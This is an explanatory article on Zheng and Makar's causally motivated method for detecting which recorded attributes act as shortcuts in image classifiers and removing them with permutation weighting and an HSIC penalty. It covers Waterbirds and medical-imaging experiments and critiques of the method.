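# Zheng and Makar on identifying and removing multiple shortcuts

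## Shortcut learning and the method for one known shortcut, 2021 to early 2022

Jiayun Zheng and Maggie Makar are computer scientists at the University of Michigan. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes a two-step way to train image classifiers that do not rely on misleading features of their training images. The first step uses statistical tests to find which of many recorded attributes mark such features. The second trains a model that should stay accurate when those attributes are no longer correlated with the correct label. Makar came to Michigan as a postdoctoral fellow in 2021, and the University of Michigan, in *Maggie Makar receives NSF CAREER Award to develop machine learning models*, describes her research as being at the intersection of machine learning and causal inference.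 The 2022 paper extends a method that she and five co-authors had built for a single, known feature, and takes most of its theory from that earlier work.

A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the labels on a set of training examples. It can use any property of the examples that helps, including properties unrelated to the task. A shortcut is a feature of the input that predicts the target label (the thing the model should predict) in the training data but may stop doing so elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They described networks that recognise cows on grass but miss cows on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and then used that hospital's pneumonia rate to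 make its prediction. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not make shortcuts go away.

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing birds from one photograph collection on backgrounds from another, so that waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds mostly against land. The target label is the type of bird. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way, to minimise average error, classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average and 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A much stronger penalty on large network weights, a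 common way to reduce overfitting, lowered the worst-case figure to 21.3%, because a network that can no longer fit every training image first fails on the rare ones. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 84.6% by combining the strong penalty with a training objective based only on the error in the worst-off group. This required knowing the background of every training image.

An auxiliary label, written V, is an extra attribute of each example that is available during training but not at test time. Hospitals often have several of these labels for each scan, such as the patient's sex or the type of machine.

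### The causal graph

In *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) asked what a good classifier should ignore, given the process that generates the images. They presented the paper at the AISTATS conference in March 2022, ten months after a first preprint with the same title (2021). They start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

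In the graph, the target label Y helps to produce the image X. Researchers call this an anti-causal setting because the model predicts a cause from its effect, such as a bird's species from its appearance in a photograph. Y affects X only through an intermediate quantity X*, which can be thought of as the species' visible features, such as feet, bill and plumage. The auxiliary label V also affects X, since the background fills most of the picture. Y and V are correlated, but neither causes the other. Placing a duck against a meadow, for example, does not change its species. The correlation usually comes from an unrecorded third factor, such as where the data were gathered.

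Another important assumption is that some unknown function would recover X* exactly from X. This means the background may distract from the bird but never hides the bird. An X-ray so badly exposed that the lung disappears would violate this assumption.

With one auxiliary label, the graph lets the whole population be written as a product:

P(X | X*, V) · P(X* | Y) · P(Y) · P(V | Y)

The first two factors describe how images arise, and there is no reason for them to change when the model moves to a new hospital or lake. The last factor describes the correlation between label and shortcut, which can easily change. Makar and colleagues therefore defined a family of test distributions in which P(V | Y) can take any form while everything else, including the overall frequency of each label, stays fixed.

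If bird and background agree in 90% of training images, a classifier that looks only at the background is right 90% of the time on the training distribution, 50% of the time where bird and background are unrelated, and 10% of the time on a flipped distribution, where they disagree in 90% of images. A risk-invariant predictor has the same expected error, or risk, on every distribution in the family, including these three. A classifier that answers "landbird" to every picture is also risk-invariant, because the share of landbirds never changes, so invariance alone doesn't make a predictor useful. The goal is the optimal risk-invariant predictor, the one with the lowest risk among all risk-invariant predictors.

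### Why the ideal distribution leads to it

One member of the family has no correlation between Y and V. Zheng and Makar call it the ideal distribution and write it P°. In the waterbird example with equal numbers of each type, the four combinations are equally common under P°.

Under P°, information about the bird reaches the image only through X*. Once X* is known, the rest of the image adds nothing about Y, because it depends only on V and noise, which are unrelated to Y. So the probability of "waterbird" given the whole image equals the probability given X* alone, and the predictor with the lowest possible risk under P° depends only on X*. That predictor is also risk-invariant, since P(X* | Y) and P(Y), which determine the joint distribution of X* and Y, are the same across the family. No other risk-invariant predictor can have lower risk on any distribution in the family, because it would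 then have the same lower risk under P°, where the X* predictor is already optimal.

The argument's first step fails on the training distribution, because there the background carries information about the bird. When X* leaves some doubt about the type of bird, as with a juvenile whose plumage is ambiguous, the most accurate predictor will use the background. If X* fully determines the type, a robust predictor could in principle be as accurate on the training distribution as any other. Makar and colleagues mainly had this second case in mind. In practice, though, the shortcut is easier to learn, and a network trained on limited data picks it up anyway.

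Nobody has images from P°, but the training images can be used in their place if they satisfy a condition called overlap. Every combination of target label and shortcut value that could arise at test time must occur in training. Formally, any combination with positive probability under P(Y)P(V) must also have positive probability under P(Y, V). Waterbirds narrowly meets this condition, with 56 waterbirds on land. If it had none, reweighting the other images could not provide information about how waterbirds look on land.

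### The weights

Makar and colleagues turned the training sample into a stand-in for P° by giving each example a weight:

u = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v)

The numerator is how often the combination would occur if the label and shortcut were independent, and the denominator is how often it actually occurs. With binary labels, both can be found by counting. For balanced labels that agree 90% of the time, the weights are as follows.

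| Combination | Share of training images | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Landbird on land | 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 0.25 |
| Landbird on water | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 0.25 |

With unlimited data, a model that minimises the weighted error converges on the X* predictor. With limited data, the fitted model depends heavily on which few rare images happened to be in the sample, because each counts nine times as much as a common one. By a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, 10,000 images at 90% agreement give averages about as precise as 3,600 unweighted images would. At 99% agreement, the figure is about 400. A large network can also memorise the rare images, including their backgrounds, after which their extra weight has no further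 effect.

### The penalty

The second ingredient uses the same graph, which implies that X* is independent of V under P°. The internal features of a model that relies on X* alone should therefore have the same distribution whichever background the image has. Makar and colleagues split the network into a representation φ(X), the features computed from the image, and a final layer h that turns these features into a prediction. During training, they added a penalty whenever the distribution of φ(X) differed between images with V = 0 and images with V = 1.

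They measured the difference by maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. The squared MMD between two groups is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across them. With a suitable kernel it is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical. Training then minimises

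(weighted prediction error) + α · (weighted MMD between φ(X) at V = 0 and φ(X) at V = 1)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The kernel has a setting of its own, the bandwidth γ, which fixes how close two feature vectors must be to count as similar.

The weights have to appear in the penalty as well as in the error. In the 90% example, 90% of the unweighted images with a water background show waterbirds, against 10% of those with a land background. A perfect classifier that ignores the background would still give very different outputs for the two groups, because they contain different birds, and an unweighted MMD penalty would be large. The model could reduce the penalty only by becoming worse at telling birds apart, and more data would not help, since the bias is built into the objective. After weighting, both groups are half waterbirds, and the penalty for the perfect classifier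 is zero.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. (D'Amour worked on both papers.) They asked what must be true of a predictor whose output would stay the same if only the irrelevant attribute of an input changed. In the anti-causal graph, its predictions must be independent of V among examples with the same Y. Plain independence from V is the right condition in certain other graphs, such as one where the text of a review causes its number of "helpful" votes and a hidden common cause links the votes to the review's sentiment. Veitch and colleagues warn that a penalty built for the wrong graph may fail to remove the dependence or discard information needed for prediction.

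Their own remedy for anti-causal data was to leave the examples unweighted and compute the MMD separately within each class. This is equally sound in theory, but networks train on small batches, where conditioning on the label can give poor estimates, an objection Zheng and Makar repeat. A batch of 64 Waterbirds images contains, on average, less than one waterbird on land, so there are often none to compare with the waterbirds on water.

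The fairness literature calls the within-class condition separation (or equalized odds), with V an attribute such as sex or race. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, showed that in the anti-causal setting separation implies risk invariance, and that the algorithms people use to get accurate risk-invariant predictors come close to satisfying separation. So a hospital that wants a model to work equally well after a shift in its patients would use much the same training procedure as one that wants equal error rates for men and women.

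Choosing α and γ by accuracy on held-out data, as is usual, is risky here because held-out data from the training distribution also contain the shortcut, and the comparison is noisy even with weights. The MMD can also overfit, since a network may make the two groups look alike on the training images while they still differ on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore first discarded every setting for which the representation still depended detectably on V in held-out images. They then chose the remaining setting that predicted best.

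### What the penalty buys in theory

Makar and colleagues also worked out how much the penalty should help when data are limited. The argument is simplest for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum w·x of the inputs, with the length of w at most A. Let Δ be the difference in average input between V = 1 and V = 0 in the reweighted data. For this model, keeping the MMD below a threshold τ means keeping w·Δ between −τ and τ, so the score can respond only weakly to changes in the direction of Δ.

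Now split each input into a part along Δ, of length at most B⊥, and the remainder, of length at most B∥. The bounds concern Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value means a smaller possible gap between training error and true error. For n examples they are:

- without the penalty, A · √(B∥² + B⊥²) / √n
- with the penalty, (A · B∥ + τ · B⊥ / ‖Δ‖) / √n

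If A = 1, B∥ = 3, B⊥ = 4, ‖Δ‖ = 2, τ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 5/100 = 0.050 without the penalty and (3 + 0.2)/100 = 0.032 with it. Reaching 0.032 without the penalty would take about 24,400 examples.

The advantage is largest when the shortcut is conspicuous, with a large part of each input lying along Δ and the two groups far apart. When ‖Δ‖ is small, the second formula gives no advantage. Neither formula involves the correlation between Y and V, so Makar and colleagues could claim better use of limited data even where no shortcut is present, because the penalty removes a direction that does not help identify the bird. Both formulas are upper limits for a simple class of models, and they do not predict how much accuracy a deep network will gain.

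### The chest X-ray test

For a medical test, Makar and colleagues adapted an experiment from *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020). That paper showed that a network can identify a patient's sex from a single chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.96. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) It also showed that networks use such attributes to make a diagnosis when the two are correlated in the training data. In one test, the training images of heart-failure patients were skewed towards people over 63, and a network trained in the standard way had an AUROC of 0.66 on data without the skew. Jabbour and colleagues raised this to 0.84 by training the network to detect pneumonia on unskewed data and then retraining only its last layer. Their approach needs no estimate of the skew, but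 it needs a related task whose data are free of it.

In the version by Makar and colleagues, the model had to detect pneumonia and the shortcut was sex. They under-sampled women without pneumonia so that being a woman was correlated with having pneumonia in the training images, then tested on images where that correlation had changed. They concluded from their experiments and theory that penalties derived from the causal graph give more robust models, which generalise well under such shifts.

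The test is more realistic than Waterbirds in one respect, because a patient's sex naturally affects many parts of an X-ray, whereas Waterbirds images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. But the researchers created the correlation themselves, so they knew which attribute to correct for.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) reports less favorable results for the penalty. Models were trained to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays, again with sex as the shortcut and with 95% agreement between sex and the diagnosis. On test data with the correlation reversed, standard training scored 0.46, worse than guessing. Rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations and has roughly the same effect as the weights, scored 0.84. An MMD penalty alone scored 0.49, and adding it to rebalancing lowered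 the score from 0.84 to 0.77. On a set of eye scans, the combination scored slightly higher than rebalancing alone, 0.93 against 0.90, but results varied widely between runs.

This is weaker evidence against Makar and colleagues than it looks. Müller and Berens divided the representation into one part for the disease and one for sex, and their MMD penalty compared the distributions of those two parts. Two quantities can have identical distributions and still be completely dependent, so this penalty may not remove the shortcut at all. The strong performance of plain rebalancing is still relevant, because any more elaborate method now has to beat it.

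### Two limits

Zheng and Makar point out that the earlier method requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and handles only a single shortcut, marked by a binary label. The first requirement is hard to meet for a hospital that records dozens of attributes for each patient and does not know which of them leave a trace in the image.

The second limitation comes from both the MMD and the weights. MMD in this form compares two groups, so V must have two values. The weights depend on counting combinations of label values, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve binary auxiliary labels and a binary target label make 8,192 combinations, more than the number of training images in Waterbirds, so most would be empty or nearly so and overlap would fail. An age in years or a blood-sugar reading cannot be counted this way. Zheng and Makar kept the graph and the two-part objective,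 but replaced the counting and the MMD with tools that accept any number and type of labels. They also added an initial round of statistical tests to find the labels that matter.

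## How the 2022 method finds which labels mark shortcuts

Zheng and Makar designed their first step for a hospital that has many auxiliary labels but does not know which mark shortcuts. The labels can be binary, categorical or continuous. They had presented an earlier version, *Causally Motivated Multi-Shortcut Identification and Removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022), at an ICML workshop.

Their running example is diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A model grades the disease from photographs taken with a funduscope, an instrument for looking at the back of the eye. The quality of the funduscope and the patient's sex, which influences the shape of the retina, both affect the photograph. If these attributes are correlated with the disease in the training data, they are relevant auxiliary labels. Sugar intake, kidney disease, socio-economic status and cervical cancer may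 also be correlated with the disease, but they are redundant because they do not directly affect how the retina looks.

A common way to look for shortcuts is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Zheng and Makar object that user studies have found these maps of limited help in explaining what a model relies on, and that interpreting them in medicine may require an expert. Interpretation can be hard even for experts when the shortcut is sex, which ophthalmologists cannot identify from a retinal photograph better than chance. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify the sex of patients with retinopathy. The maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men,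 but the researchers caution that a map does not show which features in a region the network uses. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) also describe the features that distinguish the sexes as elusive, even with heat maps. If a diagnostic model's map highlighted the area around the optic disc, a doctor could not tell from the map whether the model was using signs of disease or of sex.

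### Why a few labels are enough

Zheng and Makar drew four causal graphs for the eye example. All four keep the structure of the single-shortcut graph, with the disease as Y and the relevant labels as V. They differ in how the redundant label fits in:

- In graph (a), high sugar intake causes the disease.
- In graph (b), kidney disease tends to occur alongside it.
- In graph (c), socio-economic status is correlated with access to a good funduscope.
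- In graph (d), cervical cancer depends on the patient's sex.

According to Proposition 1 of the paper, making the target label independent of the relevant labels, for instance by reweighting, is enough to get a risk-invariant predictor from unlimited data. The proof is the same as for a single shortcut in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. Redundant labels need no correction because they have no separate effect on the input. For example, high sugar intake changes the retina only by causing retinopathy, so a model that recognises retinopathy has no other sign of sugar intake to use.

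Finding the relevant labels mainly helps make better use of limited data. If only two of twelve binary labels are relevant, eight combinations matter instead of 8,192, and overlap has to hold only for those eight. A training set the size of Waterbirds would then average about 600 images per combination instead of 0.6. Zheng and Makar acknowledge that correcting for all twelve labels might also give a robust model with enough data, but the weights would be less stable.

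### The target test and the image test

Proposition 2 gives two properties that distinguish relevant labels from redundant ones, and each leads to a statistical test. Vᵢ stands for the label being tested, and V₋ᵢ for all the other auxiliary labels.

- **Target test:** if Y ⊥ Vᵢ | V₋ᵢ, meaning that Y is independent of Vᵢ with the other labels held fixed, then Vᵢ is not relevant and the procedure drops it.
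- **Image test:** Vᵢ is relevant exactly when X still depends on Vᵢ with both Y and V₋ᵢ held fixed. The procedure keeps only the labels for which this is true.

Both properties come from d-separation, a set of rules for reading independence from a causal graph. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain the rules in their survey, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. Correlation can travel along a chain of causes, or between two effects of a common cause, and holding the middle variable fixed stops it. A collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, blocks correlation unless it is held fixed.

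A relevant label has an arrow straight into the image. No other variable can block that arrow, so the label passes the image test.

Sugar intake and kidney disease, in graphs (a) and (b), have a direct link to retinopathy and therefore survive the target test. They are connected to the image only through the disease, though. With the disease grade held fixed, the image contains no further information about them, and the image test drops them. (Holding the grade fixed also creates a correlation between sugar intake and funduscope quality, because the grade is a collider between them. This does no harm, since the image test holds funduscope quality fixed as well.)

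In graph (d), cervical cancer is related to retinopathy only through sex. The two are unrelated when sex is held fixed, so the target test drops cervical cancer.

In graph (c), socio-economic status is connected to the disease only through funduscope quality. The target test still keeps the socio-economic label if both correlations come from unrecorded causes, because funduscope quality is then a collider. Suppose patients get a good funduscope either because they live in a wealthy area or because they attend a specialist clinic that sees advanced cases. Among patients with a good funduscope, the poorer ones are then more likely to come from the specialist clinic, and so to have severe disease. Holding funduscope quality fixed therefore creates a correlation between socio-economic status and disease. The image test drops the label because holding the disease grade fixed closes the path again.

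So the image test alone would sort all four labels correctly. The target test is still useful because it needs no images and makes the image test easier, since every label it drops is one less to hold fixed later. In simulations with one to five variables held fixed, Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012) found in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* that a test misses more real dependence with each variable added. The target test also removes labels that affect the image but have nothing to do with the disease, such as whether the photograph shows a left or right eye. These would pass the image test, although a model gains nothing from using them.

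The tests rely on several assumptions about the labels, including that none of them results from the image. For example, a doctor's decision to refer a patient after looking at the photograph would pass the image test without being a shortcut, so someone has to exclude such labels by hand.

The target label also has to be precise. Retinopathy has five grades, including "no retinopathy", and high sugar intake could be associated with worse damage within a single grade. Sugar intake would then still be associated with the image when the grade is held fixed, so the image test would keep it, and the training step would treat real signs of disease as a shortcut.

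The proof for the target test relies on a third assumption, that no other recorded label fully explains the correlation between a relevant label and the target. This assumption is less of a problem than the first two. Suppose the records include the hospital, and the hospital explains both which camera took the photograph and how ill the patients are. With the hospital held fixed, the camera no longer predicts the disease, so the target test drops the camera even though it marks a shortcut. But the hospital then passes the image test in its place, and weights that make the disease independent of the hospital also make it independent of the camera.

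### Shortcuts that nobody recorded

The method can select only from the recorded labels, so its tests cannot detect a shortcut that has no label and is not correlated with any recorded label.

If a recorded label is correlated with an unrecorded shortcut, the result can be misleading. In graph (d), suppose the hospital recorded cervical cancer but not sex. Sex still affects the photograph and is still correlated with retinopathy, but the tests can no longer hold it fixed. Cervical cancer is then correlated with both retinopathy and the image through sex, so it passes both the target test and the image test, and the procedure returns it as a relevant label.

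Correcting for cervical cancer would barely help. Most women have never had it, so they share the value "no" with all the men, and reweighting leaves the correlation between sex and retinopathy almost intact. A closer substitute for sex, such as a hormone level, would remove more of the correlation. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) warns more generally that unknown confounding variables can produce the dependence or independence that a test finds. When a label passes both tests, users should therefore check whether it stands in for another variable before concluding that the label itself is the shortcut.

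### Replacing the image with predictions

Testing for independence is much harder with images than with ordinary variables. For the eye data, Zheng and Makar used colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. Each consists of 268,203 numbers, and only a few of these may be related to the label.

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the usual tests become much weaker as irrelevant dimensions are added. In one simulation, they compared two bell-shaped distributions whose centres differed in a single coordinate, then added coordinates that were the same in both. The information separating the distributions stayed constant, yet a kernel test detected the difference less and less often, whatever its bandwidth. Tests of independence declined in the same way. When a kernel compares whole images, irrelevant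 pixels dominate the similarity score.

Zheng and Makar also raise this objection to an earlier approach by Subbaswamy and colleagues, which starts from a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks which variables have an unstable relationship with the target. When nobody knows enough to draw the diagram, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest building it with conditional independence tests. Zheng and Makar use the same kind of test, but first reduce the image to about as many numbers as there are labels. They train a model s to predict the auxiliary labels from the image, then run the image test on its output s(X).

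Proposition 3 states that, under certain conditions, the image test gives the same answer for s(X) as for X. Even without those conditions, if the image contains no information about a label beyond what Y and the other labels provide, neither do the predictions, because they are a function of the image. The image test holds Y fixed because the model s may well predict sugar intake better than chance by recognising retinopathy, which is correlated with sugar intake.

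The other half could fail, since s might discard information that the image contains. If 10% of patients were examined with an old funduscope and its trace in the image were faint, a model could be right 90% of the time by always answering "new", and its output would contain no information. To rule this out, the proof assumes that some model of the chosen type can predict every relevant label perfectly. For binary labels, it is enough that the error rate is lower than the share of patients in the smallest subgroup defined by the target and the relevant labels. Always answering "new" fails this weaker condition, because its 10% error rate is at least as large as the share of patients who were examined with an old funduscope and have any particular disease grade.

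### Can a model read sex and age from the retina?

Recent results suggest that even the weaker condition is hard to meet. Delavari and colleagues trained networks on 2,071 photographs of eyes with retinopathy, and the better one identified sex with an AUROC of 0.75 and an accuracy of 69%. Its error rate of 31% is too high even in the most favourable case, where the target has two values and each of the four subgroups makes up 25%.

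More data helps a lot. The largest earlier study in their comparison used about 1.8 million training images and reached an AUROC of 0.97, or an error rate of roughly 9% if the scores follow bell curves. But subgroups can be very small when the target has several grades. In Delavari and colleagues' sample, 41 of the 2,967 images (1.4%) came from men with the most advanced form of retinopathy.

Age is not binary, so the weaker condition does not apply to it, and the proof requires perfect predictions. Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images unveils sex-specific clinical and genetic*, predicted the age of 71,343 people from retinal photographs well but not perfectly, with an average error of 2.85 years. The average error was 3.35 years on data from a different study.

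The proof requires only that a good enough model exists, not that anyone can train it, so these results cannot show whether the condition holds. Failing the condition is also less of a problem in practice than in theory, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a model that outputs a probability instead of a yes or no gives the test something to detect even when it is often wrong. For age and sex, the signal is plainly strong. The risk is greater for a faint shortcut in a small dataset, where s may learn almost nothing and the image test may drop a relevant label.

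### Running the tests

The full procedure has three steps:

1. Run the target test on every auxiliary label and drop those that appear independent of Y.
2. Split the training data into two parts, and train s on one part to predict the remaining labels.
3. Apply s to the other part, run the image test on each remaining label, and keep those that still show dependence.

The split matters because a large network can memorise its training images. Its predictions for those images would then match even redundant labels, and the image test would detect dependence for every label.

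Both tests use the kernel-based conditional independence test developed by Zhang and colleagues. To check whether A and B are independent given C, the test predicts A and B separately from C and measures how strongly the prediction errors are correlated. Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so the test uses kernels to do this for a large family of smooth functions of the variables. It then calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if A and B were independent given C.

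Zheng and Makar count a label as dependent only if the p-value is below 0.001. They took this threshold from Zhang and colleagues, who used it as a rough correction for running many tests. With twelve labels there can be 24 tests. If the variables in every test were in fact independent, and the tests did not affect one another, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 71% at the usual threshold of 0.05 and about 2.4% at 0.001.

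However, this strictness guards against the less serious mistake. A false alarm makes the weights noisier by keeping a redundant label, but a miss drops a relevant label and can leave the shortcut in the model. A strict level makes misses more likely. Having twelve labels adds to the problem because the target test then holds eleven others fixed, more than twice as many as Zhang and colleagues tried in their simulations. A user with little data might do better with a looser level in the target test, leaving the image test to remove any redundant labels that get through.

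*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) also raises doubts about how well the test controls false alarms, and traces the problem to the two prediction steps. If the predictions of A and B from C are wrong in related ways, the leftover errors are correlated even when A and B are independent given C. In two simulations, false alarms occurred 10% and 21% of the time. Splitting the sample does not solve this, and if the prediction errors do not shrink as the data grow, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

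Zheng and Makar argue that their estimated set of relevant labels converges to the true set as the sample grows, because the kernel test is consistent. However, He and colleagues found a gap in the original proof of how the test behaves in large samples, and the researchers who wrote that proof acknowledged the gap. The convergence result may still be true, but the published argument does not fully establish it.

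Zheng and Makar accept that the estimated set may be wrong when data is limited. They suggest that, under additional assumptions, such errors would have only a fourth-order effect on the bound for the final model's error, so halving the errors would cut their effect to a sixteenth. They leave the details to future work, including how to measure the size of an error when a label is either in the set or not.

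## How the method removes the shortcuts, and how well it worked

After the tests select the relevant labels, Zheng and Makar train the classifier using weights and a penalty, as in the older method, but they calculate both in a new way that works for any number and type of labels.

### Weights without counting

The new weights come from permutation weighting, a technique that Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019), in *Permutation Weighting*, developed for causal inference. They wanted to estimate the effect of a treatment, such as a drug dose, from records where sicker patients may have received higher doses. This requires making the dose independent of the patients' characteristics, which is the same problem as making the bird independent of the background. Applied to shortcuts, the technique has four steps:

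1. Copy the training data and shuffle the target label Y among the examples in the copy. Each value of Y is as common as before, but Y is now unrelated to the shortcut labels.
2. Combine the real and shuffled data, and mark each row as real or shuffled.
3. Train a classifier to estimate, from Y and the shortcut labels alone, the probability that a row is shuffled.
4. Weight each real example by the odds, meaning the probability that its row is shuffled divided by the probability that it is real.

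When bird and background agree in 90% of images, waterbirds on water make up 0.45 of the real data and 0.25 of the shuffled data. Such a row is therefore shuffled with probability 0.25/0.70 = 0.357 and real with probability 0.643. The odds are 0.357/0.643 = 0.56 for a waterbird on water and 0.833/0.167 = 5 for a waterbird on land, the same weights that counting gives. A classifier can also estimate the odds for an exact age or blood-sugar reading by learning from patients with similar values, which counting can't do.

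The classifier has to use the labels jointly. Shuffling does not change how common each value is, so neither the bird nor the background alone helps to tell whether a row is real. A linear classifier would need an extra input for the interaction between them. Without it, the classifier would output 50% for every row, and every weight would be 1. Arbour and colleagues included the interaction in all their models. They also recommend averaging the weights over several shuffles, because a single shuffle can leave small correlations by chance, and they used 100 in their experiments. The pseudocode in Zheng and Makar's appendix shuffles once. Using only one shuffle should matter little for a few binary labels and a large dataset, but more for continuous labels or small samples.

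### A penalty for any type of label

*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* had suggested two ways to extend the penalty beyond two groups. The first was to compute the MMD for every pair of groups. Two binary shortcuts make four groups and six pairs, but twelve make 4,096 groups and about 8.4 million pairs, and a continuous label has no groups to compare. Zheng and Makar chose the second, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures dependence between variables of any type or dimension.

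HSIC is calculated from pairs of images. Each pair gets two similarity scores from kernels: k for the images' features and l for their shortcut labels. If the features contain no information about the shortcuts, images with similar labels are no more alike in their features than other images. The usual estimate is

HSIC = mean(k · l) + mean(k) · mean(l) − 2 · mean(kᵢ · lᵢ)

where the first three means are over all pairs, kᵢ and lᵢ are the average similarities of image i to all the images, and the last mean is over images.

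Suppose half the images have a water background, and the scores are 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the features encode only the background, HSIC is 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25. If the features are equally varied but unrelated to the background, a pair of images matches on both features and background a quarter of the time, and HSIC is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.

HSIC is closely related to the MMD. It is the squared distance between the joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent, as Hu, Sejdinovic and Evans (2021) explain in *A Kernel Test for Causal Association via Noise Contrastive Backdoor Adjustment*. With suitable kernels, it is zero only when the variables are independent.

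The new penalty, like the MMD penalty, has to use the weights. Zheng and Makar took a weighted version of HSIC from Hu and colleagues, who built it to test whether a treatment affects an outcome when other variables influence both. Zheng and Makar replace the treatment with the shortcut and the outcome with the model's features, and they adjust for the target label.

Hu and colleagues also found in simulations that the test worked with the true weights, but gave too many false alarms with estimated weights when the adjustment variables were strongly related to the treatment. The equivalent here is a strong correlation between the target label and the shortcut, which is when a model's performance benefits most from using the shortcut.

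The full training objective is to minimise

(weighted prediction error) + α · (weighted HSIC between φ(X) and the relevant labels)

where φ(X), α and the kernel's bandwidth γ have the same roles as before.

In the appendix, Zheng and Makar reuse the older method's complexity bound with the same threshold τ, but τ should probably be √τ because HSIC is a squared quantity. Under the definitions in Gretton and Györfi, which they cite, an HSIC of at most τ guarantees only that the largest covariance between the features and the labels is at most √τ. This makes the guarantee weaker when τ is small. For example, if τ is 0.1, √τ is about 0.32.

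### Choosing among trained models

Zheng and Makar train one model for each combination of α and γ, then choose among them in two stages, as in the older method. The first stage now uses the weighted HSIC between features and relevant labels on held-out images. They shuffle the data to break the link between the two, recompute HSIC, and repeat this 100 times to see what values arise by chance. They reject any model whose real HSIC exceeds the cut-off set by the shuffled values. Among the remaining models, they pick the one with the highest AUROC.

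The main text sets the significance level at 0.001, but the pseudocode uses the 99.5th percentile of the shuffled values. With only 100 shuffles, both cut-offs are close to the largest shuffled value, which a model with independent features would exceed about 1% of the time.

As in the selection step, such a strict level guards against the less serious mistake, here discarding a good model. The filter rejects a model only when the evidence of dependence is strong, so a model that still partly uses a shortcut can pass, especially if there are few held-out images. The older method used a level of 0.05, which rejects more models. The pseudocode also does not specify weighting the AUROC in the final choice. An unweighted AUROC on data like the training data would favour whichever surviving model still uses the shortcut most.

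*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* provides some evidence for selecting models in two stages. In its comparison of versions of the older method on Waterbirds, the weighted penalty made the largest difference, and two-stage selection with weighted measures improved robustness further.

### Two shortcuts in bird photographs

For their first experiment, Zheng and Makar gave Waterbirds a second shortcut by adding small black patches that imitate camera artefacts. In the training data, the background agreed with the type of bird about 75% of the time and the patches about 65% of the time. Ten redundant labels were related to the type of bird but did not affect the image, so the tests had to find two relevant labels among twelve. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a common image network, already trained on a large collection of general photographs. The researchers ran the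 experiment 10 times, with new labels and new combinations of birds, backgrounds and patches each time.

When Zheng and Makar ran the image test on the predictions s(X), the selection step identified both shortcuts in all 10 runs. On the raw images, it identified both in one run and only one shortcut in the other nine. Each image had 49,152 numbers, so this result fits their argument that kernel tests miss real dependence in high-dimensional data.

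However, the redundant labels were easy to reject. According to the Zheng and Makar appendix, each appeared in only about 1% of examples, so about 90% of images had none of the ten. Tests have difficulty detecting the effect of a label this rare, so even a poor procedure might have dropped many of them. In a diabetes clinic, redundant labels such as kidney disease would be much more common. All ten also followed graph (a), in which the redundant label affects the target. None resembled socio-economic status or cervical cancer in the eye example, which are correlated with a shortcut. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the tests find real shortcuts than that they exclude redundant labels.

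Zheng and Makar then compared their method with six baselines. One was standard training with an L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights. The others varied which labels to correct for (those selected with s(X), those selected from raw images, or all twelve) and whether to add the HSIC penalty to the weighting. They tested every model on the training distribution, the ideal distribution, and a flipped distribution in which the background agreed with the bird about 25% of the time and the patches about 35%.

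They published the AUROCs only as a chart, but describe the order:

- On the ideal and flipped distributions, the full method did best.
- The two other models with an HSIC penalty came next, ahead of every model without one.
- On the training distribution, the full method was about as good as the best models. Standard training did not come first there, although it was free to use the shortcuts.

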